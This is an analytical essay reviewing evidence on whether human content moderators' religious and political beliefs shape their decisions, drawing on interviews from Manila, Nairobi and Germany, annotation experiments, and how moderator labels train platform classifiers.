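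According to Sana Ahmad, contractors penalize moderators first with a warning, then with a move to simpler work, and finally with dismissal if they still don't improve. The notice period usually lasts one to three months, during which moderators don't receive their usual wages. Moderators in the Chatterjee study were often new graduates who hoped for a start in the digital economy at a time when jobs were scarce. A supervisor told one group of freelancers that they could leave if they couldn't meet the targets.

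Auditors usually check only a sample of a moderator's decisions, so aiming for exactly 95 percent agreement is risky. If they pick 100 decisions at random, a moderator who would match the auditor on 95 percent of all her decisions has about a 38 percent chance of scoring below 95 through bad luck. If she would match on 98 percent, the chance falls below 2 percent. A moderator who needs the job therefore has good reason to follow her own opinion over the auditor's in fewer than 5 percent of cases.

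Moderators also have reasons besides pressure to conform. *Interpretation Makes All the Difference*, a Stanford thesis based on interviews with TikTok moderators, argues that they cope with limited agency by coming to see themselves as part of the organisation, and that company culture gives them further incentives to follow its guidelines. The thesis isn't a study of India, but the new graduates Sana Ahmad met were attracted by famous brands and might respond similarly.

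This is a serious objection to the idea that moderators decide borderline items by conviction, but it has two weaknesses. First, the penalties also apply to slow work, so a moderator will try to guess the auditor's answer only if she can do it quickly. Second, the auditor has beliefs too. If a devout auditor marks down moderators who keep permitted nudes, a secular moderator may learn to delete them. The whole team's decisions would then reflect the auditor's religion, and a comparison between its devout and secular members could find no difference.

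A moderator also needs feedback before she can guess well what an auditor will decide. She may see ordinary bikini pictures every day and soon learn what the auditor thinks of them, but a bikini with a goddess on it may turn up once a year, and the auditor may never check that decision. In her doctoral thesis at the Indian Institute of Management Indore, *Commercial Content Moderation (CCM)* (2026), Kataria found that novel and complex content overloads moderators and makes them spend time looking for information. Handling simple content, even when it is disturbing, becomes habitual with repeated exposure, which lets them perform steadily. Kataria works for Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, and thanks its business teams for their part in the research, so moderators may have been guarded with her, although a finding of overload does little to flatter an employer.

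Convictions therefore seem most likely to matter when a post is unfamiliar, because the moderator has no habit to rely on, no record of what the auditor prefers and too little time to search the guidelines. She may also skip the post, as the audio moderator did, and leave the decision to a colleague with different beliefs.

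## Moderators judging political conflicts in their own languages

Moderators in Manila often judge political disputes in languages they can't read. In Nairobi, Ethiopian moderators judged posts about a war in their own country, and some of them didn't know whether their families were still alive. They needed no translation and could usually tell whom a slur targeted, but they also had far more reason than an outsider to care who won the war.

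People have accused the Ethiopian moderators in Nairobi and a team of Persian-speaking moderators in Germany of political bias. Arabic-speaking moderators mostly describe a more ordinary problem: companies hire them for their Arabic, then send them posts from countries where people speak it quite differently.

### Arabic speakers and other people's dialects

In *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) studied how platforms treat posts from Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. She interviewed six current and former moderators at contractors in the region, six people who had worked on policy, safety or research at Meta, Twitter, YouTube or TikTok, and two digital rights advocates. She also held five online focus groups and surveyed 111 users. Her study is part of a series by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American digital rights group. The series also covers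 Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua.

The word *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Contractors tested recruits on Arabic dialects but then gave them posts from any Arab country. One moderator told Elswah that most of the team's mistakes came from not understanding the language. A moderator who wrongly deletes a joke about religion may therefore have misread it, as can happen with machine translation in Manila.

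Religious norms appear in her findings mainly as part of the rules. TikTok divided the Middle East and North Africa into three zones, each with its own list of slurs and cultural rules. A woman in short sleeves was unacceptable in the zone that covered the Gulf, Sudan and Yemen, but acceptable in the other two. A secular Tunisian assigned to the Gulf might have to act against a video that she considers harmless, and she would then be following the rules against her own convictions. A devout colleague who acted against a similar video from Tunis would be overriding the rules.

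The moderators found these regional rules confusing and poorly explained. Some experienced moderators wrote their own lists of interpretations for new recruits. If the writer of a list had strict ideas about decency, recruits could apply those ideas even if they didn't hold them.

Meta, X and YouTube mostly use one set of rules worldwide. Former employees gave Elswah practical reasons for this, and others said it keeps governments from dictating the rules. But uniform rules can still reflect some governments' politics. A former Meta employee said the company had built its list of dangerous individuals and organisations by combining American, British and EU lists. This is better evidence than Riesewieck's two conflicting accounts of where Facebook's list of terrorist organisations came from. The moderators Elswah quotes don't discuss the list. They complain that the rules are unclear, but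 none says that a particular rule is wrong.

About 40 percent of the surveyed users said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, and most of these suspected political reasons. They could not see who or what had made the decision. Creators in the region noticed, for example, that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allahu Akbar", a phrase people use in prayer and to express joy. The speed suggests that software hid them, and a researcher at a social media company thought that nobody on the team training it had known enough to object.

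### Who gets the job

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. Most were academics or worked at start-ups. Only four came from safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok, so the study's evidence on platforms' hiring comes from a few people.

One expert recalled that a social media company had only two Arabic-speaking moderators during the Arab uprisings of 2011. Another said their own company had assigned Kenyan moderators content in Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Even when a company employs moderators who know the right language, posts may not reach them, because software often misidentifies these languages. The experts also blamed low spending on languages spoken in less profitable markets.

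A researcher working on Tamil argued that reviewers' experience matters as well as their language. The researcher's team asked feminist activists and survivors of harassment to label abusive comments. These labellers recognised "shuttlecock" as an insult to Muslim women who wear the burka. They also flagged comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of a wider pattern of harassment, which the researcher thought the mostly male gig workers companies hire would have missed.

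The first example requires only knowing the insult, which anyone can learn. The second is harder because a survivor may notice a threat that a man overlooks, or her experience may lead her to read one into a clumsy compliment. Only the rest of the conversation could show which is happening, and moderators often can't see it.

### Ethiopian posts reviewed in Nairobi

In the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, Ethiopian federal troops, Eritrean troops and Amhara militias fought Tigrayan forces from November 2020 to November 2022. An estimated 600,000 people died. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026) reports that militiamen murdered Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan professor, after Facebook posts called him a traitor and demanded his death.

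Facebook's Ethiopian moderators worked in Kenya for a contractor called Sama. Gebrekidan (2024), in *Content moderation*, draws on her own time there and on the accounts of more than 15 former colleagues. Sama's first Ethiopian recruits, in 2019, were 14 Amharic speakers and about 20 Oromo speakers, half of them Kenyans. It hired eight Tigrinya speakers in March 2021, four months into the war, and another twelve in 2022. (Tigrinya is the main language of Tigray, and Amharic that of the Amhara.)

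Sama treated the Amharic and Tigrinya speakers as one team. They met every two weeks to discuss posts they had disagreed on. Gebrekidan calls these meetings "another war zone". She attributes the arguments to bias in how people applied the hate speech rules, and says management couldn't resolve some of them.

Gebrekidan joined the team in the same month as the first Tigrinya speakers, but she is hardly a neutral witness, since she writes about the war with open sympathy for its Tigrayan victims. She describes the meetings without mentioning any particular post or saying which side usually prevailed. Her account is good evidence that moderators accused each other of bias, but weaker evidence that bias changed decisions.

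Ali and colleagues at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) interviewed 15 moderators who worked for an outsourcing company, which the study calls by a pseudonym. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*, reports that, according to the study, the company settled disagreements by majority vote and the "larger ethnic or gender group consistently wins", whether or not it is right. *Think Outside the Data* repeats the point about dominant ethnic groups but cites Iyer for it, so it isn't separate evidence. The 15 moderators covered several African countries, and some may never have judged an Ethiopian post.

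If Sama had voted this way and everyone had sided with their own language group, the Amharic speakers would have won 14 to 8 in 2021. In 2022 the Tigrinya speakers would have won 20 to 14, assuming the number of Amharic speakers hadn't changed. The result could have reversed even if the posts and the rules had stayed the same. Real votes surely didn't split so strictly by language, since speakers of one language don't all share an ethnicity or an opinion. But a group that is a minority in the country can be a majority in the office, so the national balance of power doesn't show which group a vote would favour.

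#### Experts disagreed too

Disagreement alone doesn't prove that Sama's moderators were swayed by ethnic loyalty. For the same DAIR study, seven people with close knowledge of the conflict, including journalists and activists, spent four months labelling 340 posts from X and at first disagreed on 71 percent of them. Their project described the war as a genocide of Tigrayans, so they probably didn't take opposing sides in the war, whereas Sama's moderators might have.

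Some of the difficulty comes from words with more than one meaning. In Tigrinya, as Ali explains, *Woyane* means "revolutionary", but other Ethiopians and Eritreans may use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party. Platforms may ban attacks on an ethnic group that they would allow on a party. One moderator could therefore sincerely read a post against the *Woyane* as an attack on her people, and another could just as sincerely read it as criticism of politicians. To accuse either of an override, someone would have to show that she knew which meaning the writer intended.

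People close to a conflict can still lack the knowledge they need to judge posts about it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia*, one post in the study said "Clean the cockroaches" in Amharic, and the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans "cockroaches". An expert who had been in Tigray during the war missed the meaning because the government had cut off the region's internet. Another expert, who lived abroad and had been archiving hateful posts, recognized it at once.

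After five meetings, the experts' rate of disagreement fell to 40 percent. Iyer reports that 51 percent of the labels from a majority vote would have differed from those the experts reached by discussion. Discussion can also produce wrong labels, so this doesn't mean that half the majority-vote labels were wrong. In some cases one expert persuaded the others, perhaps as much through persistence as through knowledge.

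#### What the companies say, and other explanations

Meta has answered criticism of its work in Ethiopia in general terms. After Amare's son and others sued it, the company said that it employed "staff with local knowledge and expertise" and was improving its ability to catch violations in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya (Fortune, 2022). Meta did not mention partiality among reviewers in that statement. X, whose posts the DAIR experts labelled, did not respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked for comment.

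Understaffing may explain more of the hate speech that stayed up than moderators' bias does. An internal Meta document from 2020, reviewed by Amnesty International (2023), warned that the company's measures in Ethiopia were "not enough". Other leaked documents showed that its software couldn't adequately detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, according to the International Crisis Group, which also cites a ratio of one moderator for every 64,000 Ethiopians. That ratio probably refers to Facebook users, because a country of some 120 million people would otherwise have had nearly 1,900 moderators, and Gebrekidan's numbers add up to 42 in spring 2021. With so few moderators, a post calling for murder could easily stay up because nobody had read it.

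People above the moderators could also make errors. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions, examined an Ethiopian post that accused an ethnic group of taking part in atrocities. Meta had restored the post, and the Board found its explanation for restoring it incorrect. In the Board's view, the post contained an unverifiable rumour that could contribute to violence, which the rules prohibited. The post, the rule and the decision are all on record, but nothing connects the mistake to anyone's ethnicity.

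Moderators who know a conflict well may also be within reach of the people fighting in it. According to court documents described in Digital Watch's *Ethiopian content moderators claim neglect by Meta*, members of the Oromo Liberation Army, a rebel group, threatened moderators who had removed its posts and demanded that they restore them. The contractor allegedly said the threats were made up before it moved one moderator to a safe house. A moderator who gave in would override the rules out of fear, possibly against her own political views.

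### Persian-language reviewers in Germany

In May 2022, after the Iranian government cut food subsidies, people protested in several provinces. State media largely ignored the protests, so Iranians followed them on Instagram and noticed that some videos were disappearing. Reviewers in Germany judged Persian-language posts for Instagram through a contractor, Telus International.

One current and one former reviewer said that Iranian intelligence officials had offered them money to remove the accounts of journalists and activists, according to the BBC's *Instagram moderators say Iran offered them bribes to remove accounts* (2022). The former reviewer said the offers were €5,000 to €10,000 per account. Both also accused some colleagues of "pro-regime bias", and the former reviewer said he personally knew some who took instructions from Iran. A source in an earlier BBC Persian report, summarised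 by Iran International, said that such colleagues reported posts anonymously from their own phones during breaks, then went back to work and removed them.

Telus said it believed the claims were false but was investigating. It argued that its processes prevented reviewers from bringing political opinions into their work. Meta said that it saw no evidence for the claims, that its detailed rules left no room for bias, and that recent audits of the Persian-speaking team had shown high accuracy. It also said it distributed posts at random, so no reviewer could count on receiving a particular one.

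A third former reviewer defended the team, calling its members "decent people who follow the company's guidelines". This reviewer may not have known about any misconduct. The two accusers report offers of money but don't name any account that a colleague deleted in return. A bribe would also be a different motive from political conviction, although someone who already supported the government might find it easier to accept.

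Random distribution makes the alleged scheme difficult but not impossible. Iran International's source said there were over 400 Iranian reviewers. Suppose that 20 of 400 worked together and reported the same video ten times. If each report created a separate task, the chance that at least one of the 20 received it would be about 40 percent. If Instagram merged the reports into one task, the chance would be 5 percent. The two accusers also claimed that auditors checked only about a tenth of their decisions, and the former reviewer said that getting caught lowered a reviewer's accuracy by at most a point or two.

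All three reviewers agreed that some of the deletions had a simpler explanation, which was that Meta's rules banned calls for the death of a head of state and protesters were shouting "Death to Khamenei", Iran's supreme leader. In Iran, "Death to..." is a common way of expressing discontent and rarely a real threat. Mahsa Alimardani, an Oxford researcher, had documented more than 200 removals during protests over water shortages in July 2021, and considered the platform's treatment of such slogans a clear problem. Vice News reported that Meta then allowed the phrase for two weeks.

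A supporter of the government and a supporter of the protesters could therefore both correctly delete the same video, and both would pass an audit. An auditor would also have trouble catching a reviewer who applied the ban strictly to protesters but excused threats by the other side, unless the auditor compared many of her decisions about both. Meta's accuracy figures make widespread overrides less likely, but they don't rule out such selective strictness.

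### Distance or a stake

Elswah wants moderators to judge only posts in their own dialect. Shahid and colleagues go further and suggest that governments could require platforms to hire local moderators. They point to India's 2021 rules, which require large platforms to appoint complaints and compliance officers who live in the country. Both proposals would reduce misunderstandings like the one about the pumpkin. But a Tunisian who judges only Tunisian posts will spend much of an election judging posts about politicians she can vote for or against. And in Ethiopia and Iran, the government that would enforce a local hiring rule was a party to the conflict.

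Moving the moderators abroad doesn't remove this problem. The Ethiopians worked in Kenya and the Iranians in Germany, and both groups still reported threats or bribes from home.

Some researchers deliberately choose people with a stake in what they judge. For *ALTO* (2026), a collection of online abuse against women in African and Levantine languages, the researchers recruited native speakers through local civil society groups. Two people label posts in each language, and an expert settles their disagreements. This makes sense when the aim is to recognise abuse that outsiders miss, but in a civil war it would matter a great deal which side the expert was on.

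Judging by the evidence from Ethiopia, a partisan moderator who understands a post is still a better choice than a neutral one who doesn't, provided that someone from the other side checks her work. A Tigrayan can challenge an Amhara colleague's reading of *Woyane*, and a manager can listen to both, but a mistake about "cockroaches" will go unnoticed if nobody in the office knows what the word means.

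Such checking takes slightly more time per post. Sama gave moderators 50 seconds, while the DAIR experts had up to an hour a week for 55 posts, or about 65 seconds each. Most of the extra time went to their meetings, which a company could limit to disputed posts about a conflict. The company would then have to know which side its moderators were on, and disclosing that could be dangerous for an Iranian in Germany with family in Iran.

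## Experiments and surveys that separate belief from rule-following

The moderators in Nairobi and Germany who accused colleagues of bias did not say how many decisions it had changed, and interviews are a poor way to find out. A moderator makes thousands of decisions a week and probably remembers the upsetting ones best. Even for a post she remembers well, she can't observe what she would have decided with different beliefs.

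An experiment can help separate belief from rule-following by having people judge the same posts twice, once by the platform's rule and once by their own opinion. Nobody seems to have published a full version with employed moderators, but researchers have run several parts of it with other people.

### How the comparison works

Suppose that a company picks 200 posts. The people who wrote its rules settle the right answer for 150 of them and agree that the rules leave the other 50 open. A moderator judges all 200 by the rules. Some weeks later she goes through them again and says which ones she would remove if it were up to her. (The gap matters because people like to be consistent, and someone who has just said that a post breaks the rules may hesitate to add that it should stay.)

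Suppose a moderator's opinion matches the rules on 120 of the 150 clear posts and conflicts with them on the other 30. The 120 show how often she makes ordinary mistakes, but they can't show whether she overrides the rules, because her conscience and the rules lead to the same decision. If she gets four of the 120 wrong, haste alone should account for about one mistake in the 30. If she gets ten of the 30 wrong, her beliefs are a likely explanation for the other nine.

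If a moderator disagrees with the rules on 30 posts and gets ten of them wrong, his beliefs may be the cause, but those posts may also fall under rules that everybody finds hard to remember. To check, the company also needs to test a colleague who agrees with the rules on the same 30 posts. If he gets ten wrong too, the mistakes probably come from the rules being hard to remember.

The 50 open posts have no wrong answers, so the company can only check whether people with opposite opinions decide them differently. If they do, that would mean their convictions affect how they interpret the rules.

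### Detailed rules and short definitions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked separate groups about personal belief and about rules, so that no one's answer to one question could influence their answer to the other. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and said whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

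| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Raters who call most posts harmless will often agree by chance, so 73.9 percent agreement gives a kappa of only 0.20.

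Participants were assigned to groups at random, so those given guidelines should have held much the same mix of views as those asked for their opinion. The agreement among people using the guidelines therefore came mostly from the guidelines, not from shared beliefs. This is good evidence that a written rule can override personal opinion, at least for people who have the rule in front of them.

The short definition did not have this effect, and Röttger and colleagues found no systematic difference between the posts that divided the people given it and those that divided the opinion group. Chatterjee and colleagues found Indian moderators working from a remembered list of "dos and don'ts". These moderators may be closer to the people with the short definition than to those with the full guidelines, although an auditor's corrections would bring them back towards the full guidelines.

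Röttger and colleagues compared agreement between groups and didn't test which beliefs the guidelines had held in check.

### Deleted Arabic posts about Palestine and Israel

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked the same people both questions about posts that Facebook had deleted. During the fighting of May 2021, many Arab users accused Facebook of censoring support for Palestinians. One of the researchers, who had about 10,000 Facebook followers, published a form inviting people to submit their deleted posts. The form received 588 responses within two weeks, of which 448 were complete enough to use. About 82 percent of the usable responses concerned the conflict.

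That November, 106 annotators from Arab countries judged the posts through Appen, a website for paid online tasks, with ten people assigned to each post. They were not employed moderators, and they didn't know that the posts came from Facebook or that anyone had removed them. They checked each post against an Arabic summary of Facebook's public standards, which listed 24 kinds of violation. Then they said whether they personally thought the post should come down.

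Facebook had removed all of these posts, but the annotators found a violation of the standards in only 40.6 percent of their judgments. When giving their own opinion, they favoured removal in 28.8 percent of judgments, 11.8 percentage points below the share in which they found a violation.

#### The gap between rule and opinion

The 11.8-point gap between violations reported and removals favoured is the closest these studies come to measuring how often annotators disagree with the rules they apply. Annotators made 4,480 judgments, ten on each of 448 posts. They reported a violation in about 1,819 and favoured removal in about 1,290. So in at least 529 judgments, or 29 percent of the violations reported, an annotator said that a post broke the rules but would have kept it. The true number is higher if any annotators wanted to remove posts that they thought broke no rule.

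This shows that people fairly often report violations they would personally tolerate, but not how often employed moderators do so. Magdy and colleagues told the annotators to ignore their own views when applying the standards. They also mixed in 50 test posts with obvious answers and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 80 percent right, which may have removed some of the people least willing to follow instructions. Because the annotators couldn't delete anything, it was easier for them to say a post broke the rules than it would be for a moderator who sympathised with the user.

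The annotators agreed only somewhat more when they applied the standards (kappa 0.522) than when they gave their opinion (0.366). They still split on 279 of the 448 posts under the standards, compared with 287 by opinion. Röttger and colleagues got much better agreement from their detailed guidelines, but they used different posts, and the Arab annotators had only a sentence or so of guidance for each kind of violation.

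#### The gap between Facebook and the annotators

The larger gap is harder to interpret. Facebook may have applied its rules badly, or the annotators may have read them too generously. Some of the disagreement could also come from Facebook's internal instructions, which the annotators never saw.

One of the deleted posts reads, "May God have mercy on you, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin", and adds that Palestine wins. Yassin founded Hamas, and Facebook's standards prohibit praise for people engaged in terrorist activity. None of the ten annotators personally wanted the post removed. Magdy and colleagues explain that Arab annotators see a prayer for a dead man as common decency, while Facebook may see it as support for terrorism.

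If the rule doesn't say whether a prayer counts as praise, an annotator's decision could depend on sympathy for the Palestinians or on a habit of praying for the dead, which requires no political sympathy. To tell these apart, researchers would have to show the annotators the same prayer for a dead man whose politics they detest.

Political sympathy doesn't explain all their judgments. Eight of the ten personally wanted to remove a post that said "God damn the Jews", although 88 percent of respondents in a 2021 survey of 14 Arab countries did not recognise Israel.

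The posts aren't a fair sample of Facebook's deletions, because people volunteered them during a campaign against the company. In 93 percent of the submissions, people described Facebook as "highly biased". Two of the three researchers say they sympathise with the Palestinians. Magdy and colleagues point out that without non-Arab annotators they can't tell whether the disagreement is specific to Arabs or whether users anywhere would object to the same deletions.

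### Do beliefs predict what people find offensive?

In a larger group of studies, researchers measure people's beliefs and then ask them how offensive they find a text. The raters usually have no platform rule to apply, so the results suggest how far belief might affect moderation if nothing constrained it.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts. Five were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and five contained swearing. The table gives the correlations between raters' beliefs and how offensive they found the anti-Black posts.

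| Belief or leaning | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 |

About 26 percent of the differences between people go along with racist beliefs, 14 percent with politics and 4 percent with traditionalism, meaning respect for elders and established norms. These shares are squared correlations based on each person's average over five posts. Averaging smooths out lapses of attention, so beliefs would predict a decision on a single post less well.

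Beliefs made people stricter about some posts and more lenient about others. Conservatives were more tolerant of anti-Black posts, but they rated African American English as more offensive and objected more to swearing. Two moderators with opposite politics could therefore delete the same number of posts in a day but disagree about which ones to delete, and a contractor that compared only their totals would miss the disagreement.

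Sap and colleagues recruited only Americans and did not ask about faith. Traditionalism, probably their closest measure to the religious language of the moderators in Manila, had one of the weaker effects.

#### Between countries and within them

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 4,309 people in 21 countries, including India but not the Philippines. Each person rated 40 English comments on a five-point scale and completed a questionnaire about moral values. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) presents the ratings as a dataset for other researchers.

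Average scores by region ranged from 0.80, in both Oceania and the group of countries around China, to 1.19 in the Arab countries, a difference of about 0.4 on a five-point scale.

Differences between individuals within a country accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, about eleven times as much as differences between countries (2.9 percent) and regions (0.7 percent) combined. Someone who knows only that a moderator is Indian therefore knows very little about what she finds offensive. Riesewieck's remark that Filipinos are devout and that this naturally affects their work might be true of the average Filipino but still be a poor guide to any one of them.

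Two of the six moral values in the questionnaire, Care and Purity, helped explain the regional differences. Care is the wish to protect people from emotional and physical harm. Purity is the wish to avoid "bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation", which is close to what a moderator might mean by fighting sin.

Care and Purity both had small effects. A person who scored one point above her country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points higher, and an extra point on Purity added only 0.05. Both values were scored from 1 to 5, so if the effects are constant along the scale, the largest possible difference between two people would be 0.56 points from Care and 0.2 from Purity. The larger effect of Care fits the view of scholars who attribute moderators' devotion to the job more to care than to faith. However, raters judged written comments, many of which mentioned religious or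 sexual minorities, and Purity could matter more for nude pictures.

Half of the raters received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among them but didn't disappear. Davani and colleagues conclude that people from different regions still disagree when they have a particular definition. That holds for a short definition, but a short definition also made little difference to Röttger's raters, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen with 80 pages of guidelines.

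### What newer studies add

#### Earlier effects that survive a stricter test

A rater can appear biased because of which posts she happened to see. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found an example in a collection of hate speech ratings. Hindu raters seemed unusually lenient towards posts full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin letters. The researchers found that more Hindus than usual had happened to receive such posts and had tended to rate those particular posts as not hateful, a pattern that could be mistaken for an effect of religion.

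To reduce such errors, Maurer and colleagues reanalysed four English datasets, including D3CODE, with a model that gives every rater and post its own starting level and shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero. In two of the datasets, one on hate speech and one on offensive language, no trait of the raters predicted their ratings by itself. Both datasets recorded the raters' politics, and the hate speech dataset also recorded their religion.

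Politics did matter in combination with age, an effect that averaging over all conservatives would hide. Older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones.

Maurer and colleagues randomly split the D3CODE raters into two equal groups and analysed each. Care, unlike purity and the other traits, predicted ratings by itself in both groups. About half of the effects they found in D3CODE appeared in both groups, so the rest would have depended on who happened to sign up.

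In the fourth dataset, raters judged how toxic a comment was and whether it should be removed. Those who wanted a comment removed rated it as more toxic, but the strength of this link depended partly on how important religion was to the rater. Religious and secular people may therefore differ in how readily they go from judging a comment toxic to wanting it removed, even if neither group is stricter overall. Moderators take the same step whenever the rules leave them room for judgment.

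These methods are deliberately cautious, and Maurer and colleagues warn that they may have missed real effects, particularly where computing limits forced them to use smaller samples. Their results give reason to doubt that religion or politics has a large, uniform effect on ratings, but don't show that there is no effect.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports a clearer link with religion. Raters who considered religion important gave higher toxicity scores, and their high scores corresponded less well to a comment's severity, as judged by all the raters collectively. Religious raters who consistently applied a standard the majority didn't share would therefore look careless by this measure.

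#### Pictures and group membership

Most of this research uses text, while many of the disputed cases in Manila and India involved pictures. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), people rated how harmful AI-generated images were and commented on them. Comments that expressed Purity went with higher harm ratings (a coefficient of 0.85), about as strongly as comments that expressed Care (0.79). So disgust may play a larger part in judging pictures than the D3CODE results suggest. But people may have judged an image harmful for other reasons and then called it disgusting to justify their rating.

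People also judge a post differently when it attacks a group they belong to, though not always more harshly. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders rated content about Asians as less toxic than Asians did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A moderator with a personal stake in a dispute may therefore be more lenient than a neutral one, perhaps because she recognises a joke or a harmless use of a slur.

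#### Disagreement among people with a shared background

*That is Unacceptable* (2025) found no significant relationship between raters' demographic traits and their moral values, though with only 57 raters it could easily have missed a modest relationship. Still, an employer who inferred a moderator's moral values from her age or gender would often be wrong.

In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated the cultural appropriateness of answers from AI models, from 1 for strongly inappropriate to 5 for fully appropriate. The 50 most disputed answers each received at least one 1 and at least one 5. Hiring only native speakers therefore won't guarantee a common standard of decency, though we can't tell from these 50 answers how often Arabic speakers disagree this sharply.

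Researchers already have some of the data for the full comparison. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, lists an Indonesian hate speech dataset that records each rater's religion and presidential vote. If the same raters judged the same posts again using a platform's detailed guidelines, researchers could measure how much of any religious or political difference in their judgments the guidelines remove.

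### When the work changes the belief

In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) did test employed moderators, but they asked whether the work changes what moderators believe. People tend to find a claim more credible if they have seen it before, even if it is false. Lin and colleagues asked whether this illusory truth effect also affects people whose job is to judge what they read.

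They worked with the contractor TaskUs. In the first experiment, 199 of its moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during a shift. Each one went through three steps:

1. She rated 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false, for how interesting they were.
2. She filled in questionnaires, which took her mind off the headlines.
3. She rated 48 headlines for accuracy on a six-point scale. Sixteen were the ones she had already seen and 32 were new.

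The moderators rated 45.3 percent of the new headlines as true and 48.5 percent of those they had seen once before, a rise of 3.2 percentage points, or 7.1 percent in relative terms. These figures cover true and false headlines together, and repetition had a similar effect on both, although the abstract describes the result as a rise in belief in false claims. The moderators could still tell true headlines from false ones, rating the true ones 0.66 points higher on the six-point scale, while repetition added only 0.10 points.

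Lin and colleagues then ran online experiments with 997 people in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. This time, half of the participants rated the first 16 headlines for accuracy instead of interest. Among those who rated interest, false headlines again gained credibility when repeated, by 4.4 percent in India and 7.0 percent in the Philippines. The gain disappeared among those who had first rated accuracy.

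A second experiment at TaskUs, with 239 other moderators, had much the same result. Repetition raised belief in false headlines by 0.09 points among the moderators who had rated interest. The effect was 0.15 points lower among those who had rated accuracy, which was enough to cancel it. That difference is a rough estimate, with a plausible range from 0.02 to 0.28.

Making people judge each claim seems important. According to the *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, merely warning people that some statements may be false doesn't significantly reduce the effect, so a contractor that put such a warning in its training slides might achieve very little.

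Four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs and one for Google. TaskUs helped design the experiments with its staff and recruited the participants, and TaskUs' *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators* presents the paper as the work of its own research division. A moderation company has an obvious interest in a cheap remedy, but Lin and colleagues registered their plans in advance and published their data, and a company looking for good publicity would be unlikely to announce that its moderators start to believe falsehoods.

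The experiments don't show that belief changes moderation decisions, because no participant applied a platform's rule or removed a post. A moderator who has come to believe a rumour about vaccines may still delete it because it is on a list of banned claims. Lin and colleagues suggest that moderators could stop flagging claims they have come to believe. This is plausible where the rules ask moderators to judge what is true, but it remains a prediction.

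The experiments provide even less evidence about religion. The moderators rated their belief in God on a seven-point scale, but Lin and colleagues used the rating only as one of several controls. The effect of repetition stayed the same size with those controls included.

The full comparison is hard to run at a contractor because a moderator's queue can affect both their beliefs and their decisions. Moderators who believe a vaccine rumour might leave it up more often than their colleagues because they worked for a year in a queue full of it, where they picked up the belief from the posts and the leniency from a supervisor who lets such posts pass. To rule this out, the contractor would have to ask moderators about their beliefs before their first shift and then assign them to queues at random.

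## How moderators' decisions become safety classifiers and refusal labels

Moderators' decisions help train platforms' software, so a belief that affected some of those decisions could also affect posts that no person reviews. Whether it does depends on the steps between a moderator's decision and the trained software, which companies have described in some detail.

### From a written rule to an automatic deletion

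Suppose again that a platform bans photographs of naked adults and allows paintings. Before software can apply the rule, staff have to turn it into instructions that cover, for instance, a digital picture that could be either a photograph or a painting. Reviewers then label thousands of pictures. If several reviewers label the same picture, the company combines their answers into one.

A model trained on the labelled pictures scores each new picture between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rule. The company then sets thresholds for acting on the scores. For example, the software might delete a picture at once if it scores above 0.95, and send it to a reviewer if it scores between 0.6 and 0.95. The reviewer's decision becomes another label.

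The big platforms describe a similar process. YouTube's most experienced moderators are the first to try out the instructions for a new policy, according to Adgully's *How YouTube develops its policies to curb harmful content*. Google (2022) says it then revises the instructions until a larger and more diverse group applies them with similar accuracy, which can take months. It also says the findings help train its software. The experienced moderators seem to set the standard, so a belief they share could end up in the instructions.

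According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a reviewer. YouTube lets software decide alone only when the software's confidence level is very high, and in most cases sends the post to a trained reviewer.

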